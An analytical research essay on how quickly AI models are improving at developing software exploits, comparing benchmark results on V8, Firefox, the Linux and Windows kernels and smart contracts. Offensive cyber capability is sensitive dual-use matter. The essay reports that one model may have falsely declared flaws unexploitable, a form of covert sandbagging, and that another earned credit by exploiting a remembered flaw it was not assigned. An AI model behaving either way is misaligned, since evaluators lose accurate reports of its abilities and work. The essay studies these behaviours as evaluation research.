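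Some newer models working alone did worse than their predecessors had with the researcher's help. DeepSeek V3 solved both exercises with help in 2025, but DeepSeek v3.2 failed even the easier one unaided. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved both with help, while Gemini 3 Pro solved only the easier one alone. Forescout saw small command errors distract Gemini 3 Pro until it abandoned its original plan, and suggests that a person would have put it back on course. This fits Esage's argument, since the researcher had been supplying part of the feedback loop. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks, so its failure isn't evidence about its ability.

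Models improved even faster at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. On the harder task of each kind, the gap between the two success rates grew from 38 percentage points in 2025 to 75 in 2026. This is weak evidence for a lasting lag because the sample is so small that one model's result changes a 2026 success rate by 12.5 points. The finding tasks had also become too easy to measure further progress. Rik Ferguson, a Forescout vice president, told Infosecurity Magazine in *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* that widely available models were "exceeding human capability", but two models solving two short exercises can't support that claim.

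*Good News for Script Kiddies* (2025) rewrote five security teaching exercises to try to keep models from relying on solutions they may have seen in training. No model produced a working exploit for the rewritten versions, but GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt. More reliable models would soon have succeeded if those errors fell in different places each time, but a step that failed every time would be a bottleneck. We can't determine which happened from the number of errors alone.

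### A lag that moves to the next stage

An intermediate view is that models will master exploitation one stage at a time, and a lag will reappear at each new stage. Once they can take over a browser tab, they may still struggle to escape its sandbox, chain several exploits together or make the result reliable. They may then struggle with an unfamiliar device even after they can do all of this on familiar software.

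In Calif's earlier work on MIE, for example, a researcher found two flaws in macOS on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May the team had an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of a Mac protected by MIE. Apple had spent five years building that defence. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif says the model found the flaws quickly because, once it has learned to attack one class of problem, it can attack nearly any problem in that class. But MIE was new, and Calif credits human experts with helping to bypass it.

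Calif did not report how far the model or the experts would have got alone. A week is also a very short time for a new defence to delay a team. The case suggests that models still lag on new mitigations, but an attacker with the right experts may not have to wait for the models to catch up.

The models in ExploitBench also stalled at different stages. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41 flaws but built no primitives, so it stopped a stage earlier than Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview got beyond that memory in 21 cases and achieved code execution in 18 of them. Its weakest step was still the one that had stopped Opus 4.7, so in this test the obstacle became smaller but stayed at the same stage. A new obstacle might have appeared at the browser's outer sandbox, which the test did not include.

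No result can refute the intermediate view if it is stated loosely, because there will always be some target that models can't yet exploit. If models learn to escape browser sandboxes, its supporters can point to phones, and after phones to hospital equipment.

This view becomes testable if forecasters fix the stages, targets and required success rates in advance. ExploitBench does part of this by listing 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to executing the attacker's code. A forecaster could add escape from the outer sandbox, then predict that when a model first achieves code execution on half the flaws, it will complete full chains on fewer than 5% of them, and that models will take at least another year to complete full chains on half. If exploitation instead follows general coding skill after a short delay, models should complete full chains on half the flaws within months.

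A fair test also has to compare finding flaws with exploiting them on the same target, because a model that can do neither on a new phone shows no exploitation lag there. In Calif's case, the model does seem to have lagged in exploitation, because it found the flaws quickly but needed more help with the exploit.

Defenders sometimes move the lag to harder targets by adding new mitigations. Apple introduced MIE to break existing techniques, and a model can't have read about bypassing a defence that didn't exist when its training ended. Researchers could measure the time between each new mitigation's release and the first exploit that a model builds against it without expert help. The lag is persisting if that time stays about as long from one mitigation to the next, and disappearing if it shrinks towards zero, even though there will always be a newest mitigation.

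Forecasters should write down their predictions before testing the next model, because experts have sometimes underestimated what was possible. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview achieved much more with a flaw than experienced exploit researchers had expected it to allow. In one case, the model used a route that Lee and the researcher who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably.

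## Whether coding ability has predicted exploitation so far

If exploitation skill tracks general coding skill, models that program equally well should be about equally good at developing exploits, and a model that programs much better should also be much better at developing them. Labs and academics have published enough scores since March 2026 to test both predictions roughly, but the best-known score covers far fewer bugs than it seems to.

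### The Firefox result without its two easiest bugs

Anthropic later turned the March experiment into a benchmark with the same target and goal. The model receives the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and makes five attempts from each category, or 250 in all. It has to survey the crashes and pick a promising one to exploit. It gets half marks for a controlled crash, in which it determines some of the values the processor is using, and full marks for code execution.

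Mythos Preview wrote exploits in 181 of those 250 attempts (72.4%). Carlini and colleagues report that it got as far as a controlled crash in another 29.

Mythos Preview wrote about ninety times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, which wrote only two, but this doesn't mean it could exploit ninety times as many bugs. Anthropic found that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. When the researchers removed those bugs and repeated the test, full code execution fell to 4.4% of attempts. Anthropic published this result as a chart, and the 4.4% figure comes from *Firefox 147*, a page in an independent online summary of the system card.

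So the 181 successes mostly show how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise and exploit the best available bugs. That reliability matters to an attacker, who needs only one exploit, but the total is a misleading measure of how many different bugs the model could exploit. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

In the repeat without the two bugs, Mythos Preview achieved at least a controlled crash in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 84.0% when the bugs were included. But it achieved a full exploit in only about 5% of those cases, down from 86%. Nobody has established whether the remaining bugs were too hard for the model or whether most of them could never have given it code execution.

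Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, did better without the two bugs, achieving at least partial success in 12.0% of attempts, up from 4.4%. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had recognised the two bugs as the best candidates but could not build primitives from them. Without them, it explored more widely and found bugs it could handle. A model can therefore score lower because it chooses a target beyond its ability.

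Claude Mythos 5.1 has come close to the maximum score on the original version of the test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 245 exploits in 250 attempts for Mythos 5.1, 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. These scores include the two easy bugs, so even 98% doesn't show that a model can exploit more than a couple of the bugs in the set.

### ExploitGym and its ceiling

ExploitGym is a better measure of breadth because it assigns a particular vulnerability to each of its 898 tasks. Of these tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues give the agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the target, but not the patch. In the main test, the agent has one two-hour attempt, with mitigations off, to run unauthorized code and fetch a freshly generated secret. A separate AI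 judge then reads the transcript to check whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Secrets fetched through any flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
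| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many of the assigned flaws as Opus 4.6, so its advantage in the Firefox test did not come only from two convenient bugs. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. GPT-5.5, whose version date is seven weeks after GPT-5.4's, exploited more than twice as many flaws in total, and kernel exploits rose from one to 22.

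Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain. Agents often found an easier flaw near the assigned one and used that instead. An attacker could use those exploits too, and counting them narrows the lead to 226 against 210. GPT-5.5 also did better on the kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas. The test conditions may also have slightly favoured Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues report that it had an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Anthropic's own runs relied on a single AI judge, and human experts who checked 58 exploits found that it had wrongly accepted two that used an unrelated flaw. None of these problems could explain the difference between 157 and 15.

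The 60–70% ceiling exists because the set includes many crashes found by fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues did not filter out the ones that can't lead to code execution. They don't have a working exploit for every task, so they could give Epoch AI only an estimate. Epoch uses the midpoint, 65%, or about 584 tasks. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks, which is 27% of the estimated 584 exploitable ones.

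The 65% is an estimate, and experiments have confirmed less than half of it. All of Wang and colleagues' runs, including some that lasted six hours, solved 239 tasks, so at least 27% of the set is exploitable. It is hard to tell whether the remaining tasks are exploitable. In one V8 task, the supplied input crashed only a debug build of the engine and caused a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 still used that flaw to execute code, although its exploit failed once the researchers restored the mitigations.

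In September, OpenAI reported a highest score of 42.4%, for its new model GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30.4% for Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Opus 5. If the estimated ceiling is right, Astra solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

Part of the rise from 17% to 42.4% may come from easier conditions. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol with their production safeguards off and without the six-hour limit, although it believes removing the limit made little difference. The spring scores came from two-hour runs. In six-hour runs, Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, so a short limit understates the ability of strong models most. The task set has also changed, from 898 tasks to 869 in the version Anthropic describes. OpenAI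 does not state whether it left on the mitigations, which defeated most of the exploits in the spring.

### The lag on the same bugs

ExploitGym supplies the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it can't measure how far exploitation lags behind the earlier stages. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that lag. It tested whether Claude models, given recent security patches, could trigger the repaired flaws, and then whether they could exploit them.

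The first part used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received the public code change and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the maintainers' test for the bug. A PoC counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the new one. The researchers then gave the model a successful PoC and asked for an exploit that read a secret file. The model had three attempts per flaw at each stage.

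The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the model had to compare compiled files and work from automatically reconstructed code. A PoC had to crash the system, and an exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control.

| Target and model | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited | Difference in success rates |
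|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 33 points |
| Firefox, Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 50 points |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 48 points |
| Windows, Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 71 points |

The lag between triggering a flaw and exploiting it was smaller for the stronger model, Mythos Preview, than for Opus 4.8 on both Firefox and Windows. Mythos Preview also triggered more flaws, so its smaller lag reflects better exploitation rather than fewer flaws to exploit. It still failed to exploit six of the Firefox flaws and ten of the Windows flaws it had triggered, though some of those may not be exploitable. The lag would probably be larger if the models had no patch to help them locate the flaws.

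Exploits still cost far more than PoCs, about 16 times as much each for Mythos Preview on Windows. Its 18 PoCs cost about $2,200 in total, or $122 each, while its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. In March, Anthropic had said that exploiting a Firefox bug cost an order of magnitude more than finding one. The targets and tasks differ too much to reveal a trend, but there is no sign in these figures that the cost ratio has fallen.

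Opus 4.8 came close to a Windows exploit several times. It gained the ability to read and write kernel memory and found where the kernel's code was, but it couldn't combine these primitives into full control. Perhaps this last step requires something that coding practice doesn't teach. Opus 4.8 may also be less reliable at every step, and a further experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives some support to that explanation. They gave three models 50 attempts at a PoC for each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 were therefore much further apart in consistency than in total PoCs, where they had 14 and 11. A model that often needs several tries to trigger a bug will struggle more when it has to complete many such steps in a row.

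Models that are about equally good at finding flaws can differ greatly in how well they exploit them, as one of Anthropic's internal tests shows. The model has to find an unknown memory error in a fully patched open-source program and turn it into the most serious attack it can. The latest version of the test uses about 830 entry points into 228 projects. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of attempts, respectively. However, Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on only four.

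### Exploit scores beside coding scores

Mythos Preview was much better at programming than Opus 4.6, and also better at developing exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 77.8% for Mythos Preview and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The benchmark tests long software engineering tasks. Mythos Preview's failure rate was therefore 22.2%, slightly less than half of Opus 4.6's 46.6%.

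Small improvements in coding could produce many more exploits because they compound over many steps. Of the 584 ExploitGym tasks that Epoch treats as solvable, Opus 4.6 solved 2.6%. If each exploit takes ten equally hard steps, that corresponds to a failure rate of about 31% per step. If this rate halved to about 15%, in proportion to the drop in failures on SWE-bench Pro, the model would solve about 21% of the tasks, fairly close to the 27% that Mythos Preview solved. The choice of ten steps is arbitrary, but the result hardly depends on it, since five steps give 24% and twenty give 19%. The improvement in coding could therefore account for most of the tenfold increase in exploits.

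The fit is worse for newer models. The next table uses the coding scores from OpenAI's September announcement, which lists the Claude models' scores under Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. These are the public versions of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, with the same underlying models but different safeguards.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
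| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 57.9% | 42.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 67.4% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 47.5% | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 69.9% | 53.5% | 44.5% | 28.4% |
| Opus 5 | 73.7% | 53.4% | 52.6% | 22.0% |

Astra and Opus 5 score within half a point of each other on DeepSWE and FrontierCode, and Astra is about five points ahead on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. Yet Astra solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks. If each task took ten equally difficult steps and the highest possible solve rate were 65%, Astra would have to fail about 4% of steps and Opus 5 about 10% to produce these results. None of the three coding benchmarks shows a comparable difference in failure rates.

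Opus 5 and Mythos 5 make a cleaner comparison because Anthropic trained both. Opus 5 is ahead on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench and nearly level on FrontierCode, so coding scores would predict that it exploits at least as well. But it scored 22.0% on ExploitGym, against 28.4% for Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, it completed exploits in 52.4% of attempts, against 88.4% for Mythos 5, though the two gained at least partial control about equally often (87.2% and 90.0%). Opus 5 also took control of fewer programs in Anthropic's open-source test. Sol and Mythos 5.1 have almost identical exploit scores despite a gap of more than 18 points on Terminal-Bench.

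Five models are too few to estimate how strongly coding and exploitation ability are related. All five are also very good at coding, and comparing only strong performers makes the relationship look weaker than it is across the full range of ability. OpenAI compiled the table to advertise its own model, and the agents' tools and time limits differed. A gap of two or three points may therefore mean little, but these problems are less likely to explain why Opus 5 scores below Mythos 5 on three separate exploit tests.

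Coding scores therefore predicted fairly well how much a new generation of models would improve at exploitation, but they poorly predicted differences among the strongest models in September. The benchmarks may miss a programming skill that matters for exploits, such as persistence with a debugger. Alternatively, developers may have trained some models on more security work than others, as Beren suspected of Mythos Preview, or deliberately held some back. Outsiders can't distinguish between these explanations without knowing what each model was trained on.

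### Why Opus 4.7 fell behind Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7's result is the hardest to reconcile with forecasts of exploit skill based on general progress. The model is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved seven ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.7 gave up. It spent an average of 14.4 minutes of the two hours available on each task, while Opus 4.6 spent 66.7, and it made only a fifth as many model calls as Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 frequently stopped after deciding that the flaw could not be exploited. It may often have been right, since about a third of the flaws probably can't be exploited. But its seven successes took 22.1 minutes on average, longer than its overall average, so it probably abandoned some tasks it could have solved.

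The researchers also ran Opus 4.7 below its maximum reasoning setting because it often ended its runs early. They ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at the maximum, so the two Opus scores come from slightly different tests.

Safeguards could also have contributed less visibly, through reluctance that models acquired in training. Wang and colleagues had permission to switch off the filters that normally block exploit requests, but this doesn't remove such reluctance. They counted 36 open refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. They don't report any for Opus 4.7, but a model that has learned to avoid exploit work might declare a flaw unexploitable instead of refusing. Such avoidance is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake using the transcripts alone.

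Anthropic may also have deliberately limited the model's exploit skill during training. If so, the low score would reflect that decision more than any limit on what coding skill can achieve. In April, Carlini and colleagues announced that new safeguards would arrive with an upcoming Opus model, but those safeguards were meant to detect and block dangerous outputs, which is different from training a model to be worse at exploits.

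Other tests make it unlikely that Opus 4.7 lacks ability in general. It built primitives for 12 of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 recent thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to reproduce one of the harder attacks. These results fit early stopping better than a loss of skill, but training against particular kinds of exploit could also explain why Opus 4.7 did well on some tests and poorly on others.

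A direct check would be to repeat ExploitGym at the maximum setting and tell Opus 4.7 to continue whenever it stopped early. If its score rose well above that of Opus 4.6, the original result would be a poor measure of its ability. If it worked for the full two hours and still solved only a handful of tasks, its progress in coding would not have carried over to exploitation. In either case, forecasters have reason to be cautious about the published score, because a developer's choices about persistence and refusals can affect a score more than a generation of progress does.

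### Epoch's trend in cyber ability

Single benchmarks depend heavily on such choices, so Epoch AI's combined index, the Cyber-ECI, is a useful check. Most of the benchmarks in it test exploitation. Epoch drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

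These figures compare models' ability to develop exploits with that of earlier models, so they don't measure how far it lags behind their ability to find vulnerabilities. The best models scored close to the maximum on every test Epoch could find of discovering vulnerabilities in source code, and Epoch was unsure how much Mythos Preview had improved at this. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, after earlier AI tools had already searched the code. If discovery improved only modestly while exploitation jumped ahead of its trend, the lag must have narrowed in the spring of 2026.

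Epoch's result therefore supports a short delay more than a lasting lag. Even at the bottom of the interval, Mythos Preview is three months early, which would be surprising if a step that coding progress can't improve had been holding exploitation back. Harder targets than those in these benchmarks could still involve such a step.

Anthropic's own index of general ability gives weaker support to the idea that coding caused the jump. That explanation requires a broad improvement, and the index did rise more steeply with Mythos Preview, though how much more depended on the method. But Epoch distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Something in the later training made a large difference. Coding scores for both versions would show whether programming improved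 by a similar amount over the same period.

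## Whether scarce knowledge holds models back

AI's lag in exploit development may persist partly because exploit developers publish so little of what they know. How much this matters depends on which of three kinds of knowledge a model lacks, because models acquire each kind differently.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How a model can acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a target | Where one version of V8 stores an object's type | Read about it, or work it out from the source code or a running copy |
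| General methods | How to turn a confusion between two types of data into a primitive | Read published exploits and conference talks, or rediscover the method |
| Unwritten craft | Which of several half-working ideas to pursue | Practise on tasks with a verifier |

Facts about a target are the least likely to stay scarce, since a model with the source code and a debugger can usually find or measure what nobody has written down. Strong models can often manage without the source code. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs behave. Its 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, so no model should have seen their code in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores suggest that a lack of published facts will rarely stop a model that has a copy of its target,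 although understanding a program isn't the same as exploiting it.

Published methods are scarce mainly for new defences such as Apple's MIE, but exploit developers rarely write down their craft for any target. Models might learn it through practice instead. Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd, which builds training environments from real flaws in open-source software and supplies them to AI laboratories. In some environments, the model has to trigger a flaw, and in others it has to build primitives and take control of the program. An automatic check shows whether each attempt worked. Bugcrowd has an interest in saying that this training works, and it gives no figures for how much models improve.

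### What ExploitBench measures

ExploitBench gives models most of the facts they would otherwise lack, so it is a good test of whether they also lack methods or craft. For each of the 41 flaws, Lee and Brumley give the model V8's source code from just before the fix, the patch, a short description, working copies of both versions and the usual debugging tools. They don't supply a PoC, though many of the patches include a test that exercises the flaw. V8's normal mitigations stay on. Professionals get paid for this kind of work. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw in the version of V8 it has deployed, even if the flaw is already public.

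The 16 capabilities fall into five tiers. Software built into V8 checks the higher tiers with a new challenge each time. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside V8's isolated area, the software hides a random number there, gives the exploit the address and checks its answer. The next table covers six of the nine models and shows on how many of the 41 flaws each one reached each tier. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the counts combine its results from all three.

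| Tier (number of capabilities) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code (2) | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw (3) | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Primitives inside the isolated memory (4) | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Primitives outside it (5) | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control of execution (2) | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

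In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the only public model to escape the isolated memory in these runs. On one flaw, it could redirect the processor to any address, one step short of code execution. It completed that step only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

All of these developers could train on the same published exploits and talks, so a shortage of public methods can't by itself explain why Mythos Preview succeeded 18 times and Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview may have reasoned better about the program or had more practice. It may also have memorized more of its training data, which would make its score a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar flaws.

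Lee and Brumley looked for signs of memorisation and found 429 submissions with hardcoded memory addresses. None earned credit, because the addresses changed between rounds. But a memorised exploit could still pass if it computed the addresses at runtime. In the transcripts, the models seemed to recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, and to build their exploits from the patch. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

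### Exploits that models could not have copied

The best evidence that models can go beyond published methods is Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702. (Public flaws carry CVE numbers, which begin with a year.) The flaw was already well documented. *From the Vulnerability to the Victory* (Lee and Yun, 2024), presented at a security conference, had explained it, together with an exploit for Google's reward programme. (This is Haein Lee, not Seunghyun Lee of ExploitBench.) Google's rules required a success rate above 80%, so an exploit could qualify and still fail occasionally. The public exploits for this flaw depended partly on chance.

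Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, using a plan that Seunghyun Lee and the person who wrote the reward-programme exploit had privately rejected as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee wrote that the model carried out the plan "cleanly and flawlessly" with no public account of the technique to follow. The facts were public, but the model had to find the method and make it work. It did not manage this in every run, since it averaged 12 of the 16 capabilities over three runs.

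Brumley offers a second example, CVE-2024-0519, as proof that Mythos Preview was not just memorising, since nobody has published an exploit for it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* adds that human researchers had failed to reproduce the flaw for over a year. Mythos Preview got further than anyone had publicly, but still fell well short of a working exploit. The results on Lee and Brumley's website show that in the main test it only reached the faulty code, and that it built primitives inside the isolated memory when the test software prompted it to keep going.

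The same results contain a small test that Lee and Brumley do not discuss. Three of ExploitBench's flaws have 2026 numbers, and Cheng and colleagues state that the training data of all the Claude models they tested ended by 1 January 2026. Mythos Preview's training data is therefore unlikely to have included descriptions of these flaws, yet the model achieved code execution on one and built primitives on the other two.

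SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues' test on smart contracts, offers more cases of this kind, because all 12 of its thefts came to light after that date. A model had eight attempts at each contract to find the flaw and write an attack that stole the contract's money in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated $35 million. The next best took about $20 million.

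A model clearly doesn't need to have read about a particular theft to reproduce it. With only 12 contracts, though, the true success rate on similar ones could still be below 80%. The flaws in those contracts may also have resembled older ones whose exploits are public. SCONE-bench is also weak evidence of skill at attacking browsers, because a smart contract runs the same way every time and an attacker doesn't have to corrupt memory or get past randomised addresses.

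Zero-days are stronger evidence about harder software, because a model can't recall a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic describes a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities and escaped two sandboxes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports that Astra found an unknown memory error in a widely used database and exploited it to run code on the server. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

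Yet a model that searches for its own zero-days can choose a flaw that suits methods it already knows. Its success shows that known methods still work on a lot of current software, but not that the model could exploit flaws it didn't choose. To test that, researchers have to assign it new flaws, as OpenAI did in September.

### Astra's two scores

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the older flaws, so it also built a version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after that data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new set as 20 high-severity flaws in V8. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

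| Model | Original ExploitBench | June to August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% |

On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that instead gives Astra's score on the new version as 31.5%. OpenAI does not explain the change, though it warns elsewhere in the document that comparison scores may come from later versions of a model.

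The obvious reading is that Astra had memorised the old flaws and that its real ability is closer to 39%. OpenAI believes that past exposure may have inflated the 100% score, and it gives an example involving CVE-2023-6702, which Mythos Preview had exploited so well. Astra received the description and patch for this flaw but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw in the same old copy of V8, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its code.

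ExploitBench gave Astra full credit anyway. This case shows that its grading needs a separate check that the exploit used the assigned flaw, although Lee and Brumley had argued that it, unlike ExploitGym's, does not. Astra's perfect score means that it achieved code execution on all 41 copies of V8, not that it exploited all 41 assigned flaws, and OpenAI doesn't say how often it switched to another one. An attacker could use the same trick on a browser that nobody has updated, so what the model remembers is dangerous in itself, though it doesn't help against a fully patched browser.

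Mythos Preview's results also hint that familiarity helps. It achieved code execution on 11 of the 19 flaws numbered 2023 or 2024, which researchers have had longer to write about, but on only four of the 16 numbered 2025 or 2026. If age made no difference, a gap this large in favour of the older flaws would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the newer flaws may be harder for other reasons, for example because they are different kinds of bug or because V8's defences have improved.

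Memory is only one of several possible reasons for the gap between 100% and 39%. The two scores also measure different things.

On the original test, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and counted a success in any of them. It can't have scored the new test that way, because with 20 flaws the result would be a multiple of 5%. The score of 39.0% suggests that OpenAI averaged over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If it always exploited the same eight flaws and never the other 12, five attempts would still give only 40%. On the original scoring, therefore, Astra's result on the new flaws would probably lie between 39% and 92%, and the gap to explain could be anywhere from 8 to 61 points.

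Some of the new flaws may also be impossible to exploit. OpenAI warns that 100% may be unattainable for this reason, whereas Astra's result shows that code execution was possible on every copy of V8 in the original set. If five of the 20 new flaws can't lead to code execution, Astra's overall success rate of 39% would be 52% on the other 15. If Astra had an equal chance on each of those 15, it would exploit 97% of them within five attempts, and the gap would almost disappear. Equal chances are the most favourable assumption, because real attempts tend to fail on the same flaws.

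The new tasks may be harder in other ways. An agent must use the flaw it was assigned, so Astra's trick with CVE-2024-0517 should not count. OpenAI tested exploits against both V8 and official releases of Chrome for Linux, while the original test used only V8's stand-alone program.

Limits on the agents' work explain part of the older model's low score. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit" and says the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI hasn't published a similar comparison for Astra.

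Much of the gap between Sol's 11.5% on the new version and its 78.5% on the original test comes from partial credit. On the original, a model that reaches the code, triggers the flaw and builds every primitive inside the isolated memory earns nine of the 16 capabilities, or 56%, without escaping that memory. A model that did everything except execute code would score 94%. The new version gives credit only for code execution, so Sol could have scored poorly on it even if the old and new flaws were equally familiar and equally hard.

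We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of Astra's ability comes from memory. Comparing models on the new flaws is more informative. Astra scored 39.0%, or 31.5% by the later figure, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 11.5%. Neither model is likely to have read about these flaws, so Astra's lead must come mainly from better methods, craft or reasoning. Some of the lead could still come from better recall of techniques that worked on older flaws, but that recall would also help with new targets.

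The evidence suggests that a lack of published facts no longer holds the best models back much when they have a copy of the target. The evidence on methods is weaker. Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702 shows that a model can work out an unpublished method, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often, and most of the other successes may have used familiar techniques on new flaws. Craft is even harder to assess, because we can't tell from a failed run whether the model lacked experience or reasoned incorrectly.

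### How to separate memory from skill

A better experiment would compare two models whose training data ended at different times. Suppose an older model's data ended in January and a newer model's in July, and researchers test both on flaws from the spring and the autumn. The following scores are invented.

| | Flaws from spring | Flaws from autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 25% |
| Newer model | 65% | 45% |
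| Newer model's lead | 35 points | 20 points |

The newer model leads by 20 points on the autumn flaws, which neither model's training data covers, so that lead reflects its greater skill. It leads by 35 points on the spring flaws, which only its training data could cover. The extra 15 points are an estimate of how much it gained from that coverage. The autumn flaws might be harder, but that should lower both models' scores by a similar amount and leave the lead roughly unchanged. Comparing one model's scores on old and new flaws, as OpenAI did, can't correct for a difference in difficulty.

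For the estimate to be reliable, the researchers would need to keep everything else the same:

- A human expert should first exploit every flaw and keep the exploit private, so that a failure can't mean that the task was impossible.
- The researchers should repair every other known flaw in each copy of V8, which would have prevented Astra's switch to CVE-2024-0517.
- Both models should get the same number of attempts, the same limits and the same scoring on both sets of flaws.

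They would also need many more flaws. With 20 flaws and a true success rate of 50%, chance typically moves a score by about 11 points, so an extra lead of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 flaws, the typical error falls to about 3.5 points. V8 alone may not yield that many exploitable flaws in a few months, so the set would probably have to include other browsers and operating systems.

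A second experiment could test whether models lack methods or craft. Researchers could have a model retry flaws it has failed to exploit, and in a random half of the attempts give it a written explanation of the expert's method, without any code. If the explanation made little difference, the obstacle was probably craft or reasoning. The researchers could then train a copy of the model on exploit exercises from unrelated software and test it on the same flaws. If it did better, that would show that practice can teach skills nobody has written down.

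Contamination will become harder to avoid as more results are published. Lee and Brumley have put the public models' transcripts online, and the ExploitBench results page includes a request that developers not train models on them and then present those models as independently tested. These transcripts contain few complete exploits because the public models rarely produced one, but transcripts from Astra would contain many. Researchers would need to keep successful exploits private or replace the flaws every few months.

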